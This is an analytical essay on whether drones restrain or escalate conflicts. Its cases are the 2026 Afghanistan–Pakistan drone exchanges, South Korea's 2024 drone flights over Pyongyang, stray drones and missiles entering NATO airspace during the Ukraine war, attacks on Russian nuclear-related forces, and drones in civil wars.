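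The calm ended with an attack on a police compound in the Pakistani city of Kohat that killed more than 20 people. After another shootout killed six members of the security forces, Pakistan bombed eastern Afghanistan on 21 September. According to Pakistani officials, their troops stopped militants from crossing the border two days later, and Afghan forces then shelled Pakistani border posts and launched eight drones. Pakistan said it brought down all eight before they reached their targets. Early on 24 September it attacked ten sites in Afghanistan that it said the Taliban had used to store and launch the drones. An Afghan spokesman denied that Afghanistan had launched any drones and said the strikes killed four civilians, according to Newsday's *Pakistani airstrikes target Afghanistan after Islamabad accuses Kabul of drone attacks* (2026). Two other Taliban spokesmen told Reuters that the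 strikes in Khost and Paktia provinces caused no casualties.

In December the order of events was similar, but the drones came last. Gunmen killed eight people at the Reko Diq copper and gold mine in south-western Pakistan on 5 December. Pakistan blamed Afghanistan and India, which denied involvement, and on the night of 7 December it bombed a compound in the Afghan province of Nimroz. Pakistan claimed to have killed more than three dozen militants; an Afghan police official said the strike had killed three officers at a security post. The following night, according to Afghan Islamic Press' *Drone attack targeted intelligence center in Pakistan's Balochistan* (2026), the Afghan defence ministry said its drones had hit a Pakistani intelligence centre in Nushki, leaving 24 officers dead or wounded. ABC News' *Afghanistan says it struck Pakistan in retaliation for deadly airstrikes* (2026) reports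 that local Pakistani officials said they had stopped one drone, which crashed in a municipal official's compound and hurt nobody.

| Drone attack | Afghan account | Pakistani account | Pakistan's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June–1 July | Air strikes on Islamic State hideouts, with heavy casualties | Four drones shot down | A warning, then relative calm until mid-September |
| 23 September | No drones launched | Eight drones shot down before reaching their targets | Air and drone strikes on ten sites the next day |
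| 8 December | Drone strikes on an intelligence centre, with 24 officers killed or wounded | One drone stopped, no casualties or damage | By 9 December, a denial that the attack had succeeded |

These exchanges help test the view that drones restrain crises. In its narrow form, Lin-Greenberg's thesis is about how a state responds to losing a drone. It holds here, since Afghanistan lost at least a dozen by Pakistan's count and never cited the losses as a reason to retaliate. But this was a very easy test, because anyone who launches a cheap attack drone expects to lose it.

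By Pakistan's own account, it shot down all eight drones on 23 September before they killed anyone or hit anything, yet it treated the attempt itself as an act of aggression and bombed ten places in response. This casts doubt on the broader claim that drone attacks provoke less anger than other attacks. A state that sends drones on the assumption that a failed attack will have few consequences could therefore escalate inadvertently.

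Pakistan wasn't responding only to the drones, though. It had lost more than 20 people at Kohat, had already carried out air strikes two days before the drones arrived and was under mortar fire at the border. It might have bombed Afghanistan again that week anyway. The drones in the earlier attack, on 30 June, were also crude and also failed, but Pakistan did little about them. Since the weapon was the same, the circumstances must explain most of the difference in response. One of them was that Pakistan had already promised an overwhelming response to the next violation, and it would have looked weak if it had ignored one twice the size. The wargames and surveys on drone losses could not capture this kind of change over time.

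The two governments also described the September strikes differently. Pakistan's information minister, Attaullah Tarar, called them "calibrated and proportionate" and said that Pakistan did not seek escalation, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan carries out strikes on 10 Afghan sites after drone attack* (2026). The Afghan government called them shameless aggression and threatened consequences. The strikes look large compared with the eight drones that missed, but limited compared with the deaths at Kohat or the March strike on Kabul.

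If Afghanistan's denial was true, militants might have launched the drones from Afghan soil without orders from Kabul. But Tarar said Pakistan would not tolerate attacks from Afghan territory "whether by terrorist groups or by the Afghan Taliban regime itself". Under that policy, Pakistan only has to establish where a drone came from before it retaliates, not who launched it. This may push Kabul to control militants, but it also gives any group with a few drones a way to start a fight between the two states.

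Drones probably changed Afghanistan's decisions. Without them, the Taliban government could have shelled border posts or helped militants, but it could not have announced air strikes deep in Balochistan. Drones let it respond publicly to Pakistani bombing, which gave it a reason to respond each time. They affected the course of the fighting much less, in which Pakistani aircraft did most of the damage. By September 2026, the UN mission in Afghanistan had documented more than 1,100 civilian deaths and injuries from cross-border violence. The September exchange threatened mediation by China, Turkey, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, but militant attacks inside Pakistan set off each round of fighting, and those attacks would have continued if neither side had owned a drone.

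### The two Koreas

In October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, vaguely denied the flights, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny them. North Korea put artillery units near the border on standby to fire. Tensions rose sharply, but the two militaries did not clash, according to ABC News' *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026).

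On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and accused his opponents in parliament of sympathising with the North. Lawmakers voted to overturn the order, which lasted about six hours. Parliament impeached Yoon, the Constitutional Court removed him from office, and a special prosecutor began to investigate whether he had sent the drones to create an excuse for martial law.

In June 2026 a Seoul court found that former president Yoon, Kim and the head of military counterintelligence had tried to incite the North into "an armed provocation, such as a local conflict", or at least into a security crisis that would justify martial law (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026) quotes the ruling). It sentenced Yoon to 30 years for abuse of power and "benefiting the enemy", a crime that doesn't require contact with the enemy.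 The court reasoned that the drone flights had exposed South Korean military equipment to the North and led it to strengthen its readiness.

Yoon said that the flights had nothing to do with martial law. He called them a legitimate response to provocations, including thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that North Korea had floated over the border earlier that year. His lawyers argued that the verdict rested on speculation. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court rejected that argument and upheld the finding about his motive. However, it cut his sentence to 23 years because it treated the two charges as a single offence, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026). It also defined benefiting the enemy more narrowly, as requiring actual harm to the country's military interests (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year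 term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)), but found that the drones had caused such harm.

If the courts are right, Yoon was deliberately trying to escalate and meant other people to mistake this for something else. If North Korea had shelled a border island in reply, foreign analysts would probably have called it inadvertent escalation, in which Seoul sent leaflets and misjudged how seriously Pyongyang would take them. Few would have guessed that Yoon wanted North Korea to attack. Records of past drone crises may contain similar mistakes, because a government that provokes a rival on purpose has good reason to call the result a misunderstanding.

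Drones were well suited to such a scheme. A crewed aircraft over Pyongyang would have been far harder to deny, and the North might have captured the pilot. Leaflet balloons were already familiar to both sides and less likely to cause a crisis. Yoon's drone flights were new and insulting enough to invite retaliation, yet the defence ministry could refuse to say whether they had happened, and did. The case supports the worry that drones encourage governments to take steps they would otherwise avoid, though Yoon's reasons were domestic and had little to do with sparing pilots.

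The episode also supports the opposite view, because the provocation failed. South Korea's government apparently wanted the North to use force, but flying drones over Pyongyang three times drew only threats. In December 2022, five North Korean drones had crossed into the South, and one came close to the presidential office in Seoul. South Korean forces failed to shoot any of them down and Seoul sent drones north in reply, but neither side went further. Perhaps drones are too slight a provocation for either government to risk a war over. But North Korea had other reasons for caution in October 2024. It was sending troops to fight for Russia that month, and it may have suspected a trap. Prosecutors argued that the operation had risked anything from a local clash to all-out war, and the North's restraint doesn't show that they were wrong.

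The flights also made later incidents harder to interpret. Between September 2025 and January 2026, three South Korean civilians sent drones over the border four times to film the North. Two of the drones crashed there. North Korea recovered the wreckage, analysed flight logs and video, and publicly blamed Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *3 civilians get suspended prison terms for flying drones into N. Korea* (2026). It correctly traced the drones to South Korea but wrongly held the government responsible. After October 2024, it had little reason to believe South Korean officials who denied military involvement.

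South Korea could back up such a denial by prosecuting the three. Prosecutors charged them with benefiting the enemy, as they had charged Yoon, and argued that memory cards in the wreckage had revealed flight paths and so compromised South Korea's air defences. In September 2026 the court acquitted them of that charge because nobody had proved that the drones were carrying memory cards. It convicted them only under aviation law. The heaviest sentence was a suspended eight-month term for a graduate student who had flown a drone weighing more than 2 kilograms without reporting it first.

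## Could drones spread the war in Ukraine to NATO or to nuclear weapons?

Russia and Ukraine can send hundreds of drones at each other in a single night, far more than the handful South Korea sent over Pyongyang. The drones often fly close to NATO countries, which the United States has promised to defend, and some land there, which could draw the alliance into the war. Ukrainian drones have also hit radars and bombers that Russia relies on for nuclear deterrence, which could frighten Russia into using a nuclear weapon. By early December 2026 neither had happened, despite many stray drones and several attacks on nuclear forces.

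### How a drone ends up in the wrong country

Long-range attack drones usually navigate by satellite. The receiver works out its position from the signals of several satellites, and the autopilot steers towards the next point on the route. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are very weak when they arrive, and a jammer on the ground can drown them out. The drone then has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the errors build up. A heading error of three degrees puts it about ten kilometres off course after 200 kilometres. An undetected crosswind of 30 kilometres an hour pushes it another 30 kilometres off course every hour.

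Spoofing replaces a drone's satellite navigation signals with false ones. If they place the drone 40 kilometres east of its true position, the autopilot will steer west, and the drone will fly 40 kilometres west of its route. Over western Ukraine, that could take it into Poland. Ukraine jams and spoofs Russian drones to protect its cities, and Russia does the same to protect its ports and bases. Either country can accidentally send an enemy drone into a third country.

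A radar operator in that third country sees only a small object crossing the border. It could be a stray, a probe sent to see how the defenders react, or the start of an attack, and all three can follow the same track until the drone hits something or turns away. The operator can't tell which it is from the drone's type either, because the Gerbera, a cheap Russian drone, can carry explosives or fly empty as a decoy.

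### Poland, September 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, drones flew into Poland for about seven hours. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) gives the Polish government's total as 21, most of them from Belarus. The Aviationist (2025) noted early reports of five to more than 20 drones, and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, first spoke of 19 violations.

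Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down at least three drones whose paths looked threatening. An Italian early-warning aircraft and a German Patriot air-defence system supported the fighters, according to Forecast International (2025). A NATO spokesman said it was the first time the alliance's aircraft had engaged potential threats in allied airspace (TWZ, 2025). Nobody was hurt, but falling debris, probably from a NATO missile, damaged a house.

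Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones couldn't fly that far. The wreckage was Russian, so the claim about range was not credible. It is harder to judge whether Russia targeted Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, argued that one drone could have been an accident but that at least eight had been aimed at Poland.

A single spoofing transmitter can divert many drones at once, which weakens Zelenskyy's argument. The argument would be decisive if drones strayed independently. If Russia launched 400 drones, close to Ukraine's count for that night, and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of straying into Poland, the expected number of strays would be two, and the odds of 19 or more would be below one in a trillion. The head of the Belarusian general staff blamed jamming by both Russia and Ukraine. He also claimed that his forces had shot down some strays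 and exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania.

Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that the Kremlin wanted to test NATO's readiness. US President Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Tusk publicly rejected that explanation. Between these two possibilities, Russia may have chosen routes close to Poland without aiming at it and without much caring whether some drones crossed. That seems at least as likely as a deliberate test, and would fit both the large number of drones and the lack of any obvious target.

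NATO did not have to decide whether the drones were strays or a test, because its response made sense either way. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion reckless and unacceptable whatever Russia had intended. Poland invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets a member call for consultations when it feels threatened. It did not invoke Article 5, under which allies treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The allies consulted the same day (Bornio, 2025, *Consequences and complications of Russian drones in NATO airspace*), and on 12 September NATO announced a new air-defence mission called Eastern Sentry.

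If Russia was testing NATO, it faced few consequences. *Russia's drone incursions* (Buchanan Ponczek and Linnainmäki, 2025) warned that a weak response would embolden Moscow. But a harsher response was also risky, because if jamming had sent the drones off course, Moscow would have seen punishment as unprovoked escalation.

### The missile that killed two people

NATO had already faced a deadlier incident. On 15 November 2022, while Russia was bombarding Ukraine, a missile hit a farm at Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the border, and killed two people. That evening, the Associated Press cited a senior American intelligence official as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Zelenskyy also blamed Russia. Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces and considered invoking Article 4.

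American and allied officials were less sure. President Joe Biden said within hours that the missile's trajectory made it unlikely that it was fired from Russia. The next day Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target. Zelenskyy still insisted that it wasn't Ukrainian. In 2023 the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that Polish investigators had reached the same conclusion as NATO.

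If NATO had retaliated on the first evening, it would have attacked Russia over a Ukrainian missile. In this case, it helped that uncertainty slowed NATO's response. The delay did NATO little harm because no further missiles were falling on Poland and nobody's defences depended on an immediate answer. In the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025, by contrast, governments were making decisions between one night's attacks and the next.

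NATO also had good information about Przewodów because its aircraft were watching the area closely. But identification can take days. On 20 November 2026, three objects came down in south-eastern Poland during another Russian bombardment. Polish officials first described them as two missiles and probably a drone. Two days later, prosecutors who had examined the debris said all three were Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles (DeCamp, *Polish Prosecutors Say Three Russian Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Fell in Poland*, 2026).

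The Polish prime minister called the incident a likely provocation timed to coincide with European military exercises in Poland, according to PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026). Trump again spoke of a mistake, according to a headline in Semblen's press digest *Three Russian missiles hit Poland; no-fly zone planned*. Poland's operational commander estimated that Russia had fired 72 Kh-101s that night, according to Vivdych's *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old* (2026). On that estimate, about 4 per cent of them reached Poland. Jamming is a less convincing explanation than it was for the drones, because a Kh-101 can also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. But missiles do malfunction, so the three impacts don't establish what the launch crews intended.

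### Stray Ukrainian drones

Many of the drones that reached the Baltic states in 2026 came from Ukraine, which NATO supports. Ukraine attacks Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, such as Ust-Luga, which are a short flight from Estonia and across the gulf from Finland. Russian jamming around the ports can push Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states or Finland.

*Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes one such night, 1 September 2026. At about 2 am, during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border. One headed for the city of Narva, and Turkish jets took off from an Estonian base, but the drone turned back before reaching the border. Half an hour later another drone entered south-eastern Estonia. The jets didn't fire, and neither drone crashed in the country. On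 the same day, a resident found a damaged drone in eastern Romania, after a Russian attack on Ukraine.

NATO jets had shot down stray Ukrainian drones over Estonia and Latvia earlier in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Винищувачі НАТО отримали дозвіл збивати повітряні цілі* (2026). Ukraine had no reason to retaliate against countries that were helping it, so these shootdowns carried about as little risk of escalation as any could. They are weak evidence of how Russia would respond to losing a more valuable aircraft.

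Russia's reaction to stray Ukrainian drones could cause more trouble. Estonia may regard a Ukrainian drone in its airspace as an accident caused by Russian jamming. But if the drone goes on to hit the Russian port of Ust-Luga, Russian officials may suspect that Estonia deliberately let it through, even if Estonia held fire only because the drone was over an inhabited area. Any resulting escalation would be inadvertent, because neither Estonia nor Ukraine would have intended to involve NATO in the attack.

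Other drones were probably Russian. Allied fighters shot one down over Romania for the first time (The Jerusalem Post, *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time*). In mid-September 2026 Italian jets shot down another, described as "probably Russian", over central Lithuania (Daily Baltic, *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August*, 2026). Sometimes a drone's origin remains unknown. On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia, which launched an interceptor drone. The interceptor returned without establishing where the intruder came from or what had happened to it (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

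NATO has dealt with some of this uncertainty by blaming Russia for the surrounding war. *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that, after incidents in Poland and Romania, NATO ambassadors agreed in August 2026 that Russia bore "full responsibility". This is a reasonable political position because there would be no stray drones without the invasion. But it would be a poor basis for retaliation because it doesn't distinguish a drone that Russia aimed at Romania from one it lost.

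### Looser rules for opening fire

NATO's air patrols over the Baltic states began in 2004 as a peacetime policing mission, in which jets met Russian aircraft near the border and escorted them. At a summit in Ankara in July 2026, the allies decided to turn this into an air-defence mission, which lets crews destroy drones and other objects that pose a threat. Lithuania's defence ministry confirmed that the change took effect in August.

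On 1 October, Poland changed its rules for firing on unknown aircraft. Polish pilots previously had to fly close enough to see what the aircraft was. InternetUA's *Польща змінює правила дій військової авіації щодо ворожих повітряних цілей* (2026) describes the new procedure, which lets a pilot or the operational commander decide to fire based on radar data and other information, including warnings from Ukraine. Deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk said that countries normally reserve this procedure for wartime or a state of emergency.

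It allows pilots to shoot from further away and at night, when small drones are hard to see, but it also raises the risk of shooting down a civilian or allied aircraft by mistake. Poland hopes to limit that risk by closing a strip of airspace along its eastern border. Under the plan described in Notes From Poland's *Poland plans no-fly zone on eastern border* (2026), pilots would have grounds to fire on an aircraft that enters the zone from Ukraine at a certain height and speed. The zone would be between a dozen and a few dozen kilometres deep, and Tomczyk hoped to have it in place by the end of December.

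Closing the airspace would make hostile drones easier to identify. Suppose radars track 1,000 aircraft near the border, of which ten are hostile drones. The warning signs flag all ten, but also 1 per cent of the 990 innocent aircraft, or about ten more. Half of the flagged aircraft are then innocent. If a no-fly zone keeps out 90 per cent of the innocent traffic, only about one innocent aircraft will be flagged alongside the ten drones. This assumes that innocent pilots know about the zone and obey it, which a lost pilot might not.

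The zone won't help determine why a drone has crossed the border, and radar may not show whether it is Russian or Ukrainian. But looser rules don't require anyone to fire. On 17 September Poland's operational commander authorised F-16 pilots in advance to shoot down a fast-moving object if it crossed the border. The object fell in Ukraine, four kilometres from the border, according to Großwald's *Poland's Operational Commander Issues a Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for a Jet Drone* (2026). In November the military authorised shooting down a Russian drone but held fire because the drone had turned east, according to Vivdych's *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (2026).

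### A million-dollar missile for a cheap drone

The Washington Times (2025) called the use of jets and Patriots against the drones of September 2025 a "million-dollar military response". A Gerbera drone costs perhaps $10,000, while an air-to-air missile can cost a hundred times as much, not including the cost of the jet.

It is fairer to compare the price of the interceptor with the damage it prevents. If a missile costs $1 million and has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, firing it is worthwhile on financial grounds only if the drone would otherwise do more than $1.25 million of damage on average. A drone heading for a fuel depot might do that much damage, but not one heading for an empty field. For a $5,000 interceptor drone with a 50 per cent chance of hitting, the break-even point is only $10,000.

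Shooting down drones uses up missiles as well as money. Russia had fired at least 35,698 attack drones at Ukraine in 2025 by mid-September. If one in a hundred had strayed into NATO countries, shooting down each with a single $1 million missile would have cost about $357 million. NATO could afford that, but it might not want to fire hundreds of missiles it would need in a war with Russia. This gives commanders a reason to let harmless-looking drones go, but the chance to deplete NATO's missiles could also encourage Russia to send more drones.

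Cheap interceptors would protect people and conserve missiles. They would also remove a practical reason to hold fire, so NATO would probably shoot down more drones, including stray Ukrainian ones. That matters little as long as the targets have no crew. Russia's conduct fits Lin-Greenberg's thesis of remote-controlled restraint well. Russia denied responsibility for the drones it lost over Poland and did not retaliate, but it had reacted much more harshly when Turkey shot down one of its jets.

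### Should NATO fire over Ukraine?

Waiting for a missile to cross the border leaves very little time to shoot it down. A Kh-101 flying at 720 kilometres an hour would cross a 48-kilometre no-fly zone in four minutes. *Poland's top diplomat calls Russian missiles near its border a direct threat* (Zoria, 2026) reports Sikorski's argument that shooting down such weapons over Ukraine, at Kyiv's request, would be "necessary defense". A Kh-101 had already left a large crater in a Polish field in July 2026.

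In early December the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, backed Poland's right to do this, probably in coordination with Ukraine. Other allies still disagreed, according to *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw's right to down* (Katola, 2026). *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T., also quotes Rutte as saying that there was no agreement.

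Firing a few kilometres further east would not kill any Russians, and it would give a Polish crew more time to check what it was shooting at. But Russia might regard it as NATO joining the defence of Ukraine. The allies would need to explain which weapons they would shoot down and why, because intercepting a missile bound for Warsaw looks the same to Russia as intercepting one bound for Lviv. Many missiles that fly towards Poland turn before they get there, so NATO would inevitably protect some Ukrainian targets even if it meant to protect only its own. Russia might tolerate that, given how much military help it has already tolerated. But the alliance would be crossing a visible line that both sides have respected since 2022, so its caution is understandable.

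### Attacks on radars and bombers

The nuclear danger comes from Ukrainian attacks on Russia rather than from stray drones. In May 2024 Ukraine attacked two Russian early-warning radars, which watch for incoming ballistic missiles. Drones damaged a station at Armavir in southern Russia on 23 May, and three days later another drone attacked the station at Orsk, well over a thousand kilometres from Ukraine. A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia used such stations to monitor Ukrainian weapons. An American official told the newspaper that the stations had played no part in the war and that the United States was concerned about the attacks.

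On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers in an operation called Spiderweb. It had hidden 117 small drones in cabins on lorries, which drivers parked near air bases as far away as the Arctic and Siberia. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. The targets included Tu-95 bombers, which had been launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

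Posen warned that conventional operations could threaten a rival's nuclear forces and push it towards using them. Ukraine had a conventional reason to attack Russia's Tu-95 bombers, but they can also carry nuclear cruise missiles, so destroying them reduces Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Damage to a radar creates a gap through which missiles could arrive with less warning. Russian leaders might suspect that the United States, which supplied Ukraine with intelligence, had helped choose the targets, and wonder whether it planned to exploit the damage. If they expected to lose more radars and bombers, they might disperse nuclear weapons, shorten the time for decisions or consider using a nuclear weapon while they still could. Any of these steps could then alarm the United States.

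The argument is weaker here than in Posen's original case. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up an attack with, and bombers are the least important part of Russia's arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Russia had about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed, only some 200 of them at bomber bases. Russia could have lost every bomber and still had around 1,500 warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. Its other radars and its satellites could also partly make up for a damaged station. Moscow would have had much more reason for alarm if American forces had been preparing for war when the radars were damaged.

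### What Russian doctrine said, and what Russia did

In 2020, Russia published a nuclear policy that listed circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. One was an attack on critical government or military sites that would undermine the response of its nuclear forces. Early-warning radars fit that description fairly well, and bombers could too.

Vladimir Putin signed a revised version of Russia's nuclear doctrine in November 2024. He had announced the changes that September, while Western governments were debating whether to let Ukraine fire long-range missiles into Russia. The new version kept the warning about attacks that disrupt nuclear forces, and added that aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support would count as a joint attack. Another new condition for nuclear use was reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across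 Russia's border. Operation Spiderweb shows how hard such a rule is to write, because its drones took off inside Russia instead of flying across the border.

Under these conditions, Russia might use nuclear weapons but would not have to. The conditions do not specify how much damage would count as disrupting the nuclear forces, so the loss of a dozen bombers might or might not qualify. This vagueness may help to deter Ukraine and its supporters, but it also means that neither they nor Russia's own officers can be sure where the threshold is.

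Russia did not respond to the radar attacks with any visible nuclear step. After the Spiderweb raid on Russian bombers, Putin told Trump that he would have to respond. On the night of 5–6 June, Russia launched more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Ukraine and described the attack as retaliation. But Ukraine had counted 472 drones in a Russian attack that ended on the morning of Spiderweb, so the retaliation was hard to distinguish from what Russia was already doing. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the day after Spiderweb, as planned.

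### High thresholds or good luck?

The simplest explanation for why the war has not spread is that the thresholds for escalation are higher than many people feared. Russia does not want to fight NATO while its army is busy in Ukraine, and NATO does not want to fight Russia, so neither would go to war over a damaged house or a few lost bombers. Lin-Greenberg also holds that leaders usually find a way to step back. American intelligence reported in late 2022 that senior Russian officers had discussed using a tactical nuclear weapon. Their army was losing ground at the time, which suggests that defeat on the battlefield brings Russia closer to nuclear use than drone attacks do.

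Other evidence suggests that care and luck helped keep the war from spreading. Ukraine warned Poland about approaching drones in September 2025, and Belarus says it did too. NATO checked the Przewodów missile's trajectory before assigning blame. The White House said it had not known about Spiderweb in advance, which made it harder for Moscow to see the raid as American. Luck also played a part, since the Kh-101 of July 2026 landed in a field. NATO's restraint when missiles land in empty fields doesn't show how it would respond if a Russian missile hit a crowded Polish school, which has not yet happened.

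The two explanations are compatible, since high thresholds give leaders time to be careful, but they lead to different advice. If the thresholds are high, NATO can shoot more freely and Ukraine can keep attacking bombers. If leaders have been lucky, each additional incident adds to the risk of escalation.

There have been too few incidents to rule out a small risk of serious escalation. If each stray drone had a 1 per cent chance of causing it, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of a hundred incidents without any. If the risk were 5 per cent per drone, that chance would be less than 1 per cent, so the record is evidence against the highest estimates. There have been far fewer attacks on Russia's nuclear forces. Even if Armavir, Orsk and Spiderweb had each carried a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear response, which is much higher than most analysts would put it, there would have been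 about a 50 per cent chance that none of them led to one. Ukraine has a strong military reason to attack the bombers again, but its three successes are weak evidence that it can safely do so during a Russian defeat or a direct confrontation between Russia and NATO.

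## How do drones change civil wars and the borders around them?

The number of non-state armed groups launching drone attacks rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, and the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that this spread makes civil wars easier to start and harder to end, and draws in foreign governments. If this is right, neighbouring countries are also in more danger, because foreign suppliers need routes and airfields near the fighting, and the other side has a reason to attack those routes and airfields.

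The article argues mostly by example. It mentions counterexamples to the first and last of these effects, but not to foreign intervention. Statistical evidence exists on only some parts of the argument.

### More groups with drones

The figures of six and 91 come from ACLED, which records political violence around the world, and appeared in Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) found that 469 insurgent groups, militias, gangs and cartels had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The earlier figure appears to cover groups active in a single year, so the difference doesn't mean that five times as many groups now use drones.

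The number of groups is also a poor measure of how often they attack. Myanmar's resistance consists of hundreds of small units, so one country can add many groups to the total. But more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) records 364 drone strikes worldwide in 2018 and over 42,000 in 2025, including attacks by states. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounts for about four-fifths of the strikes in that period. Strikes in civil wars seem to be deadlier. Ukraine had almost half of the strikes but 16.5 per cent of the deaths, while Sudan, Myanmar and Syria together had 30 per cent of the deaths. Part of this difference may come from reporting, since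 a strike that kills nobody is less likely to make the news in Darfur than in Kyiv.

Two organisations counting drone attacks in the same country can get very different results. ACLED recorded one drone attack by Colombian armed groups in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that Colombia's defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. Both counts show a steep rise, but neither is precise enough to establish exactly how steep.

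### Do drones make rebellion easier?

A group that expects to have drones may rebel when it otherwise would not, because drones improve its chances of surviving against a better-armed government. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a commercial drone costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs several million. Rebels can buy the drones openly and fit them with explosives, and some build their own. In Myanmar, an engineer with the Karenni Nationalities Defense Force, a rebel group near the Thai border, made drones in a cave using a 3D printer, parts from Chinese commercial models and advice from online chat rooms.

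These examples are weak evidence because the rebels were already fighting. Myanmar's new resistance groups took up arms after the military coup of February 2021, many with hunting rifles, and added drones as the war went on. The Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) started making drones in 2019, eight years into Syria's civil war. Drones helped both to fight better, but they don't explain why either war began. Schwartz and colleagues also count the revival of a dormant conflict, or the growth of a small insurgency, as part of this effect. This broader definition makes the claim more plausible, but harder to separate from the claim that drones prolong wars. A group that waited to rebel until it had drones would be much stronger evidence, but the article doesn't name one.

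Governments can also use drones to find rebels before they become a serious threat. Schwartz and colleagues mention China's surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but China also detained huge numbers of people there, so no one can say how much the drones contributed.

The best evidence on surveillance comes from the American drone campaign in Pakistan. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* found that the programme was associated with nine to thirteen fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, which had suffered about 21 a month the year before. Casualties fell by 51 to 86 a month, from around 100. *The drawbacks of drones*, which studied the same campaign, found that strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Both findings could be true if militants left the area under surveillance and attacked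 people who were easier to reach.

*Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive* found that, across eighteen countries, terrorism fell after a country acquired armed drones. A summary from the MIT Center for International Studies puts the reduction at about six attacks (35 per cent) and 31 deaths (75 per cent) a year, though the researchers were more confident that terrorism fell than about how much. The results suggest that drones can strengthen governments, which would make rebellion less attractive, but they do not directly measure whether civil wars begin.

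### Intervention without soldiers

A foreign government can intervene in a civil war by giving drones to one side or by flying its own. Drones cost less than most aircraft, and because they put no crew at risk, they make intervening politically easier, as they do other uses of force. China has supplied drones to Myanmar's military government but has been reluctant to send troops.

Armed drones have also become much easier to buy. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of them. African countries received an average of about two transfers of military drones, armed or unarmed, a year between 1995 and 2019, and nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023.

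Sometimes a country can intervene just by training a few drone operators, which is a very cheap way to fight an enemy on another continent. Goxho (2026) writes that Ukrainian specialists are training separatist rebels in northern Mali to use drones guided by optical fibre against Russian forces there. Ukraine has denied supplying the rebels with drones.

Foreign intervention was increasing well before most of these sales. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that civil wars with foreign involvement have increased by more than 175 per cent since 2010, but drone transfers to Africa only rose sharply after 2019. Drones may have sped up the trend, but something else must have started it. Drones can also make intervention more dangerous, because rebels with long-range drones can attack the intervening country at home. Yemen's Houthis attacked Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE)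 this way after both had intervened against them.

### Why a civil war might last longer

Schwartz and colleagues give two main reasons why drones might prolong a civil war. Drones make the weaker side stronger, so the government can't win quickly. They also make it hard for anyone to advance. Soldiers have to gather before an attack, and a drone overhead can spot them. The defenders can then send dozens of cheap drones at troops crossing open ground. Attackers who spread out to avoid this may not have enough people in one place to break through.

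Strengthening the rebels prolongs a civil war only if the government's chance of winning falls by more than the rebels' chance rises. Suppose the government has a 3 per cent chance of winning in any month and the rebels have a 1 per cent chance. Ignoring peace deals, the war lasts an average of 1 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 25 months. If drones change both sides' chances to 2 per cent, the average is still 25 months, but the rebels win more often. If drones instead make it harder for both sides to advance and halve their original chances, the average doubles to 50 months.

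Drones might also make peace deals less likely. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that cheap drones made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate with its opponents because it could keep attacking them at little cost.

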